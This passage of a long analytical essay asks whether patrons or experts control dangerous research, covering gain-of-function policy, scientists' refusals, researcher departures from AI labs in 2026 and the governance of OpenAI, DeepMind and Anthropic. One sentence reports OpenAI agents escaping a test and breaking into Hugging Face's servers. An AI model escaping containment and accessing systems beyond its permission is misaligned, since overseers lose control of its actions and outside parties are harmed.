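Commercial money created a larger gap in oversight. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson two months before the guidelines appeared. The NIH had no authority over a company that took none of its money. In 1978 several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Those who worked with natural human genes needed a high-security laboratory, and a Harvard group flew to a British military site to use one. Genentech and its academic partners won the race with a gene built from chemicals, an approach the guidelines restricted much less.

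Members of Congress proposed several laws in the late 1970s to bring companies under the guidelines, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily. Most seem to have done so, since a company that hoped to sell medicines had good reason to look careful. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did such research there, whoever funded it. Although the city council had almost no scientific budget, it could regulate companies that the NIH could not.

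The gap did not matter much, because the experiments proved safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Asilomar shows that scientists can organise a short pause and a funder can turn their advice into rules. But the arrangement never had to stop a company from doing something both profitable and dangerous.

### Pausing dangerous pathogen research

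Gain-of-function experiments give a germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Researchers hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one. In 2011 two groups with NIH funding reported that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for a year, then resumed it.

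In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH lifted the ban in December 2017 and added a further review for such proposals (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). Only a handful of projects went through that review.

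A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The NIH announced that it would terminate such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. But in September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that the NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research.

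The replacement came almost a year late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that produces, or is likely to produce, any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The seven include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that might produce such a result must go to a single independent review body. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

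The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that research the agencies have already flagged remains suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects suspended in 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

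Experts disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, told reporters that it could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, thought it was intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the country should pay for safer laboratories instead of giving up research that might help in an outbreak.

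Scientists asked for the pause in recombinant DNA work, but the government imposed this one, and many of the scientists affected opposed it. They could not prevent it because most of them had no other patron as large. This is good evidence that patrons decide whether research stops, though it does little to show that they decide well if many of the suspended projects involved little danger.

### Why a funder can stop only what it funds

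A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment, and it can threaten to withdraw other grants from a university that breaks its rules. But it cannot ban an experiment by someone who does not want its money. A government needs a law to do that, because a law applies no matter who is paying.

The threat of losing other grants can be a powerful deterrent. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal money for the life sciences, and a private sponsor offers it $5 million for an experiment that it would have to hide. Five years without federal money would cost it $1 billion. Even with a 1% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $10 million, twice what the sponsor is offering. A company with no federal grants would not face this loss and could accept.

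A footnote in the 2026 policy acknowledges this limit, saying that "additional statutory action is required" to stop the work at all American organisations. Universities with federal funding must report privately funded research of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages them to prevent it. Organisations without federal funding need not report it, though they may find it harder to get federal money later. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research in most cases, including the design of new germs.

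Some members of Congress want to go further. In July 2025, a Senate committee voted 11 to 2 to approve a bill for new federal oversight of risky research (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). Two senators introduced another biosecurity bill in February 2026. Evans, Lim and Jeffery welcomed it because the United States "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks" (*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, 2026).

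The NIH has proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all hazardous biological research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) calls this a "paradigm shift", but the new rules would still be a condition of NIH awards. They would not bind a private laboratory without NIH support, just as the original guidelines did not bind Genentech in 1976.

A funding ban can also shift research to private funders instead of ending it. Babina and colleagues found that American researchers who lost federal money replaced part of it with private money. Pathogen researchers may find this harder, since few companies can sell the results of making a virus more contagious. If a private sponsor did fund the work, the government would know less about it than when it was paying.

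### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who held the money | Did the patron already have reasons for restraint? | Could rivals continue? | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Governments | Yes, after the Cuban crisis, and underground tests went on | Yes, France and China did | Easily, from a distance |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Governments | Yes, including cost and doubts that the defences worked | Only by breaking the treaty | Fairly easily, by satellite |
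| Biological weapons, 1969 | US government | Yes, though officials had overlooked them | Yes, the Soviet Union did in secret | Hardly at all |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mainly the NIH, then also investors | Yes, it wanted the research to continue safely | Yes, companies could do so legally | Partly in universities, poorly in companies |
| Pathogen research, 2014 and 2025 | Mainly federal agencies | Yes, political leaders wanted limits | Yes, with private or foreign money | Poorly, since much depends on researchers' own reports |

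In these cases, experts never made a patron give up something it badly wanted. When Truman wanted the hydrogen bomb, he overruled the advisers who opposed it. This fits Ramiro's suggestion that successful experts asked for something close to what their governments already wanted. But a patron may have a reason for restraint and fail to act on it for years, as the American government did with germ weapons. Experts seem most useful in that situation, because they can point out the reason and prepare a workable plan.

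A government needs easy and reliable ways to check on a rival mainly when its own restraint is worthwhile only if the rival joins in. Such checks were important for the ABM Treaty, because a country that gave up its defences wanted to know that the other had done so too. Nixon had less need of them in 1969, because he thought the United States was better off without germ weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

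These cases are well known largely because they succeeded, so they show that scientists can succeed and how, but not how often. Estimating the odds would require a list of every serious attempt by experts to limit a dangerous technology, including those that nobody has written about. The list would include failures such as the plan for international control of atomic energy and many petitions that officials ignored.

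The people who tell these stories also tend to admire the scientists in them. Von Hippel took part in later arms control efforts himself, and Gronlund is a physicist who has worked on missile defence policy. Their facts may be right, but they would naturally give scientists' arguments more credit than costs or elections. A smaller bias understates scientists' influence, because an adviser who quietly talks an official out of a bad weapon before anyone proposes it publicly leaves historians very little evidence.

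## Can researchers change the outcome by refusing to work?

Scientists who fail to persuade a patron can still refuse to work for it. If patrons decide the outcome, the work should continue at much the same pace without those who leave, but if scientists have more power, it should slow down or end, at least when enough of them leave together.

### What one departure is worth

Researchers who stay on a project they fear often say that somebody else would do the job anyway. This is usually true, but the replacement may be less able or arrive late. The effect of a refusal is the difference between what the refuser would have done and what the replacement does, plus any delay, publicity or further refusals that it causes.

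Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 equally good researchers who need 24 months to build a dangerous system. If one leaves at the start and nobody replaces her, the project finishes about a week late. If the company replaces her after three months with someone 90% as productive, it loses three months of her work and a tenth of her work for the remaining 21 months. The total loss is 5.1 months of one person's work, which delays the project by about a day and a half.

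Now suppose 40 leave at once. The company can hire only ten replacements every three months, and they are 80% as productive because it has run out of top candidates.

| Who leaves | Replacements | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | None | About a week |
| One researcher | One after three months, 90% as productive | About a day and a half |
| 40 researchers | Ten every three months, 80% as productive | Nearly five months |

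Forty separate departures of the second kind would add up to about two months, so leaving together more than doubles the effect of each person's decision. If the 40 include everyone who understands some essential part, the project may stop until somebody works that part out again.

Competition shortens these delays. If a competitor is three months behind, a five-month delay at the leading company postpones the first dangerous system by only three months, and by less if some of the 40 researchers join the competitor.

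Imitation increases the number of departures, but only if other researchers hear about them. If each departure leads on average to r others, and r is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − r), including the first. That is two people when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9.

A researcher's departure can also make a project faster and less safe, for example if she spent half her time looking for dangers and her replacement spends none.

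### Two men who refused

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

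The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the conversations in it were invented, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the Americans tested the first bomb less than seven months later, with no sign that his departure had delayed them.

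The order to keep quiet probably mattered more than the loss of one physicist, because it kept others from following his example. Rotblat later collected the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would damage their careers. He thought these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

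The scientists who stayed out of fear for their careers are of most interest here, because they might have left if others had left with them. Nobody knows how many there were. Rotblat wrote his account some forty years later, and a colleague who admitted to fear in the 1950s may have felt mostly curiosity in 1944.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, could say whatever he liked. During the war he had written a paper on predicting the path of a moving target, for use against aircraft. Afterwards, a researcher working on guided missiles for Boeing asked him for a copy. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

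Wiener's refusal could not keep the paper from the Boeing man, and Wiener knew it. He pointed out in his letter that the paper belonged to the government and that the man was free to ask there. A version of it was published as an ordinary book in 1949. Wiener could withhold his future help, which might have been valuable, but missile builders had other mathematicians. His letter is better evidence about scientists' consciences than about their leverage. He thought a scientist was responsible for what he handed over, whether or not somebody else would have supplied it.

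### The boycott of Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, to research defences against nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating pledges not to seek or accept funding from the programme. Lisbeth Gronlund, whose account of the campaign against city missile sites appears above, was one of the organisers.

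By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed a pledge to refuse funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative. About 3,700 were faculty or senior researchers, and the rest were graduate students. The signers included 15 Nobel laureates and more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments.

The programme's budget rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to roughly $2.7 billion in 1986 and around $3.6 billion by 1988. Congress gave Reagan much less than he asked for, and scientists' public doubts probably helped the members who wanted to cut his requests. But the boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. Its university office had thousands of proposals to choose from, and universities received only a small part of the money. Most went to defence contractors and government laboratories, where few people had signed the boycott pledge.

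The signers were experts, but many had expertise that the Pentagon did not need from them. A theorist at Cornell who turned down a laser contract withheld something the Pentagon could easily buy from a company in California. Many also had other sources of money and had never applied to the programme, so they gave up little by keeping the promise. The boycott is therefore a weak test of the view that experts are stronger, since that view concerns people whom the patron cannot do without.

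### Project Maven

The 2018 protest at Google did change a patron's plans. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When employees found out, more than 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which was due to expire the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a commitment it dropped in 2025.

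In this case the employees were in a strong position, because Google was risking its ability to recruit scarce AI researchers over a relatively small contract. Press reports put the initial contract at $9 million or a little more, while Google's parent company took in about $110 billion in 2017. Executives did hope that larger military contracts would follow. Belfield cited the protest as one of his reasons for thinking that AI researchers had bargaining power.

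But the demand for the technology came from the Pentagon, which turned to other technology companies. Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, took on much of the work. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the original project. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

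So the employees determined what Google would do, but they had little lasting effect on what the military could do, because it had other companies to turn to. The work may have been delayed, since Palantir had to build what Google had started, but nobody has published a good estimate of the delay.

### What researchers say they would do

Surveys suggest that AI researchers object to particular uses more than to military money as such. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics. About 17% of those invited took part, and people with strong views on ethics may have been more likely to answer.

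Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found even less hostility when they surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and more felt positive than negative. Respondents were keener on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. The sample is small, and both surveys predate ChatGPT.

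Neither survey tracked what people did when their employer took a contract they disliked. Maven is the closest thing to a check. The signers were about 5% of Google's workforce, and the dozen or so people who resigned were about 0.3% of the signers. This comparison is a little unfair, because the letter asked Google to leave the project and didn't commit anyone to resigning, and after June there was less reason to resign. Still, it would be rash to assume that 58% would resign because 58% were strongly opposed. Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also given Germany as their main reason for working on the bomb, but they didn't leave when he did.

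### The departures of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the main training stage of AI models, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his complaint that the safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

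In the terms of the worked example, the direct loss to Anthropic was tiny. Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He said he was worried about what racing would lead to. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

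Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building.

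David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit at the beginning of October and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He thought the company had "thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered too dangerous for more capable AI. He argued that it should copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

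By then Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had backed him, and OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model that failed its safety tests. The resignations may have contributed to this change of tone, but surely so did a break-in in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The break-in might have been enough on its own, so it is hard to credit Coxon with the slowdown.

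### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had not refused to work, and the two sides disagree about why. The company says an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not say what the information was. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

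Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also denied being the source of a leak to the press. They worried that if people could suddenly be fired for normal conduct, everyone else would be "left guessing where the line is".

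Outsiders can't say who is right without knowing what the staff shared. Any company would object if staff passed on secrets against clear rules, but a company that wanted its researchers to have less contact with an outside investigator would have little reason to say so. It seems safe to say that OpenAI could remove three of its best-informed critics in a week, and that the remaining staff, whatever they think happened, now have a reason to be careful, as Oppenheimer's colleagues did in 1954.

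According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, on an idea that Wang had helped to name. That group is far larger than any that resigned during the year, and a company would struggle to replace it. But the letter mentions no threat to stop work, and a collective refusal would have been much riskier than signing a petition.

### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

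On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning, asked the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to take that risk. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that for years he had minimised the dangers so that he could keep doing research he loved. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He also rejected the two usual excuses: that China must not get there before the United States, and that, among American companies, only one's own would use the technology morally.

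Bengio offered researchers an alternative employer in LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. Researchers can refuse work more easily when they have another job to go to. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but that is a small sum for this industry. At the typical cost estimated by Epoch AI, it would buy about 4.5 megawatts of data centre, less than half a percent of Anthropic's site at New Carlisle. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more, and his approach may need less computing power. He was also recruiting, which doesn't make him wrong but did give him an interest in persuading researchers to move.

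He conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that people inside have more information and resources than the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), is the clearest example of someone who accepts the warning and stays. The day after Coxon's posts, he wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

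Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that his former colleagues feel trapped. They believe that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, but that if it continues, they risk taking part in an enormous harm. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole company.

The strength of the argument for staying depends on the job. Someone has to test the models, and if a careful tester leaves, the next one may be less careful or have less standing to object. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic would have given that work to someone anyway, and it seems better for that person to be worried about the risks. The argument is weaker for a researcher whose job is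 to make models more capable, because her replacement will probably be about as cautious as she is, and her work brings the danger closer. Coxon could therefore be right to leave, since he trained models, even if Hubinger is right to stay and try to make them safe.

This defence of staying has two difficulties. It is convenient for people who are very well paid, though Benton vouches for Hubinger's sincerity and notes that he was working on these problems before there was money in them. It also assumes that the careful tester will have influence when it matters. If her employer can dismiss her for how she speaks to outsiders, she may find out too late that she had less influence than she thought.

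Benton chose a middle course and joined METR, an outside evaluator. He thinks there will be no political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing. He also thinks companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could face antitrust suits. An outside evaluator doesn't add to a company's capabilities and can speak more freely, but it still needs the company to give it access.

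### When withdrawal has bargaining power

Individual refusals have hardly ever slowed anything, which favours the view that patrons decide. The view that experts are stronger has not been fairly tested, though, because no united group of irreplaceable researchers has left a dangerous project and stayed out. Rotblat left by himself, the Star Wars signers were mostly people the Pentagon didn't need, and the customer Google's employees objected to had other suppliers. The biologists of 1974 came closest, because nearly the whole field stopped, but the pause lasted only months and had the funder's sympathy.

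Withdrawal seems to work best when the people leaving are hard to replace and go together, and when the patron has nobody else to turn to and would lose little by agreeing. OpenAI's employees met most of these conditions in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, but their aim was to get their chief executive back. A threat to leave unless the company slowed down would be harder to sustain, because some employees would not join and the company would have much more to lose by agreeing.

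AI systems that do research are likely to weaken this kind of leverage. Suppose that in the earlier example AI does half the work and 50 people do the rest. If 40% of the people leave, the project loses 20% of its capacity, and the company may be able to make up part of that by running more copies of the AI, without recruiting or training anyone. If AI does 90% of the work, the departure of 40% of the people reduces capacity by 4%. These figures assume that human and AI work are interchangeable. If the remaining tenth consists of judgments that only a few people can make, such as which experiment to run next or whether a result is real, those few could have more leverage than the original hundred. They would also be easier for the company to identify, pay and keep happy.

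Publicity may also suffer if laboratories employ fewer human researchers. Coxon reached 100 million people because he had seen the work from the inside, and fewer people would be able to do the same. This gives anyone who thinks researchers should at some point collectively refuse to work a reason not to wait too long.

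## Do researchers who found AI companies keep control of them?

Researchers who distrust a patron but don't want to quit can start their own company. If Burja and Lerangis are right that only decision-makers affect decisions reliably, this should work better than petitions or resignations. A founder can choose the research, hire people who share her worries and decide when a model is ready for release. But she still has to raise money, and investors usually want some control in return.

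In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also remove directors or sue them. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 explanation of how it meant to govern itself, Anthropic argued that these rights all push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worried about leaving AI to that pressure, and each company tried a different way to avoid it.

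### DeepMind's promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build machines with general intelligence, which meant years of expensive research with nothing to sell. Venture capitalists paid for the early work, and in January 2014 the founders sold the company to Google. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

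The sale gave Google full ownership of DeepMind. In return, the founders got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the names of the board's members, and according to later press accounts the board met only once. The promises gave the founders control only if someone could enforce them, and the founders had sold the shares that might have let them do so.

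DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win back some independence from Google. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, they hoped DeepMind would become a separate company within the group. They later proposed a legal structure used by nonprofits, arguing that one corporation should not control such powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

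DeepMind had little bargaining power with its parent company, Alphabet. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. Nearly all of DeepMind's income came from other Alphabet companies. Its leaders could have threatened to leave, but Google would have kept the code and the computers.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He had failed to make DeepMind independent, but he now ran one of the best-funded AI programmes in the world. Like Vannevar Bush, he gained authority by working within a powerful institution. Hassabis can decide a great deal about what Google's researchers study and how they test it, as long as Alphabet's leaders agree.

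### OpenAI's founders and the cost of computing

Google's purchase of DeepMind led fairly directly to the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they founded OpenAI with others, including the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman.

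OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders who could demand a return or vote the directors out. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. They agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own a majority. Sutskever objected in an email that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would be too little, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

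This correspondence became public because Musk and OpenAI later fought in court, and each side released the emails that helped its case. But both sides' emails show that the founders, who had chosen a structure that protected them from investors, decided within two years that they could not compete without investors.

In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investor whose $10 million stake grew to $3 billion would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI warned investors that it might be wise to think of their money as a donation.

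Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It also supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. Microsoft had no seat on the board, which could still put the benefit of humanity ahead of investors' returns.

### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). They did not need anyone's permission, and Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

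Investors began pressing for Altman's return that weekend. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that his company had all the rights it needed to continue the work alone. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

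OpenAI's board had the legal right to control the company, but the staff and Microsoft had the leverage. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Her position would have been reasonable if the work had ended with the company, but the same people would probably have continued it at Microsoft, with its computers and no nonprofit board overseeing them.

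The crisis is good evidence that legal authority is not enough to keep control of a company, but it does not clearly show that patrons have more power than experts. Nearly all of a scarce group of specialists acted together and got what they wanted within days, which the atomic scientists never managed. But they wanted the same thing as the investors, so the crisis did not show whether they could have prevailed if Microsoft had sided with the board. Many also had money at stake, because employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

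The crisis also did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. Employees who thought the board had dismissed a good chief executive without a clear reason had little reason to support it. If the directors had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous, the staff might have been divided.

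### What OpenAI's nonprofit can still decide

Later investors made their funding conditional on changes to OpenAI's structure, a plain case of resource dependence. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment if the change was not complete by the end of 2025.

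OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and had no financial stake in the company, prevented this. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Investors got a more conventional company, but not one completely separate from the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. Profits are no longer capped, so the investor whose $10 million grew to $3 billion would now keep all of it.

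According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general leaves the foundation with two important powers:

- It appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove any of them.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

A group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation does not make these ordinary decisions, so its committee can stop a release only if it learns about the problem in time and steps in.

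Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

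The power to halt one model's release may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because employees who would follow a popular leader to another company have much less reason to leave over a postponed release. But the committee would still be asking a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing to delay its income. Outsiders may not find out how often the committee tries to halt a release, because OpenAI has to publish very little about how it governs itself.

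### Anthropic's trust

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They set it up as a public benefit corporation rather than a nonprofit, and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose a majority of Anthropic's directors but cannot profit from the company's success.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect a growing number of directors. It now elects four of seven. The trust is supposed to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their successors, for one-year terms.

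Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If it objected to a decision about a model, it would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Anthropic never expected the trust to handle ordinary business. Its job was to ensure that the leadership had reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of always trying to be first to market.

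Under this arrangement, as in Szilard's Bund, a small group of worthy people picks its own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker it was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The first trustees included Christiano, who knew the technical problems well. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought they looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

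The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by October it had not replaced him. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, so it would not have a majority until it filled the seat. Until then, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote if the board split evenly.

### Selling shares without selling votes

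Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's, learned that they needed enormous sums for computing. In April 2026 the company committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. It also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, offering 980 million at $83 each, for about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy more, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other companies privately bought another $26 billion of shares on the same terms (Anthropic, 2026).

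Investors who pay this much might expect to gain control. The company's prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gave them very little. It divided the stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
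| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

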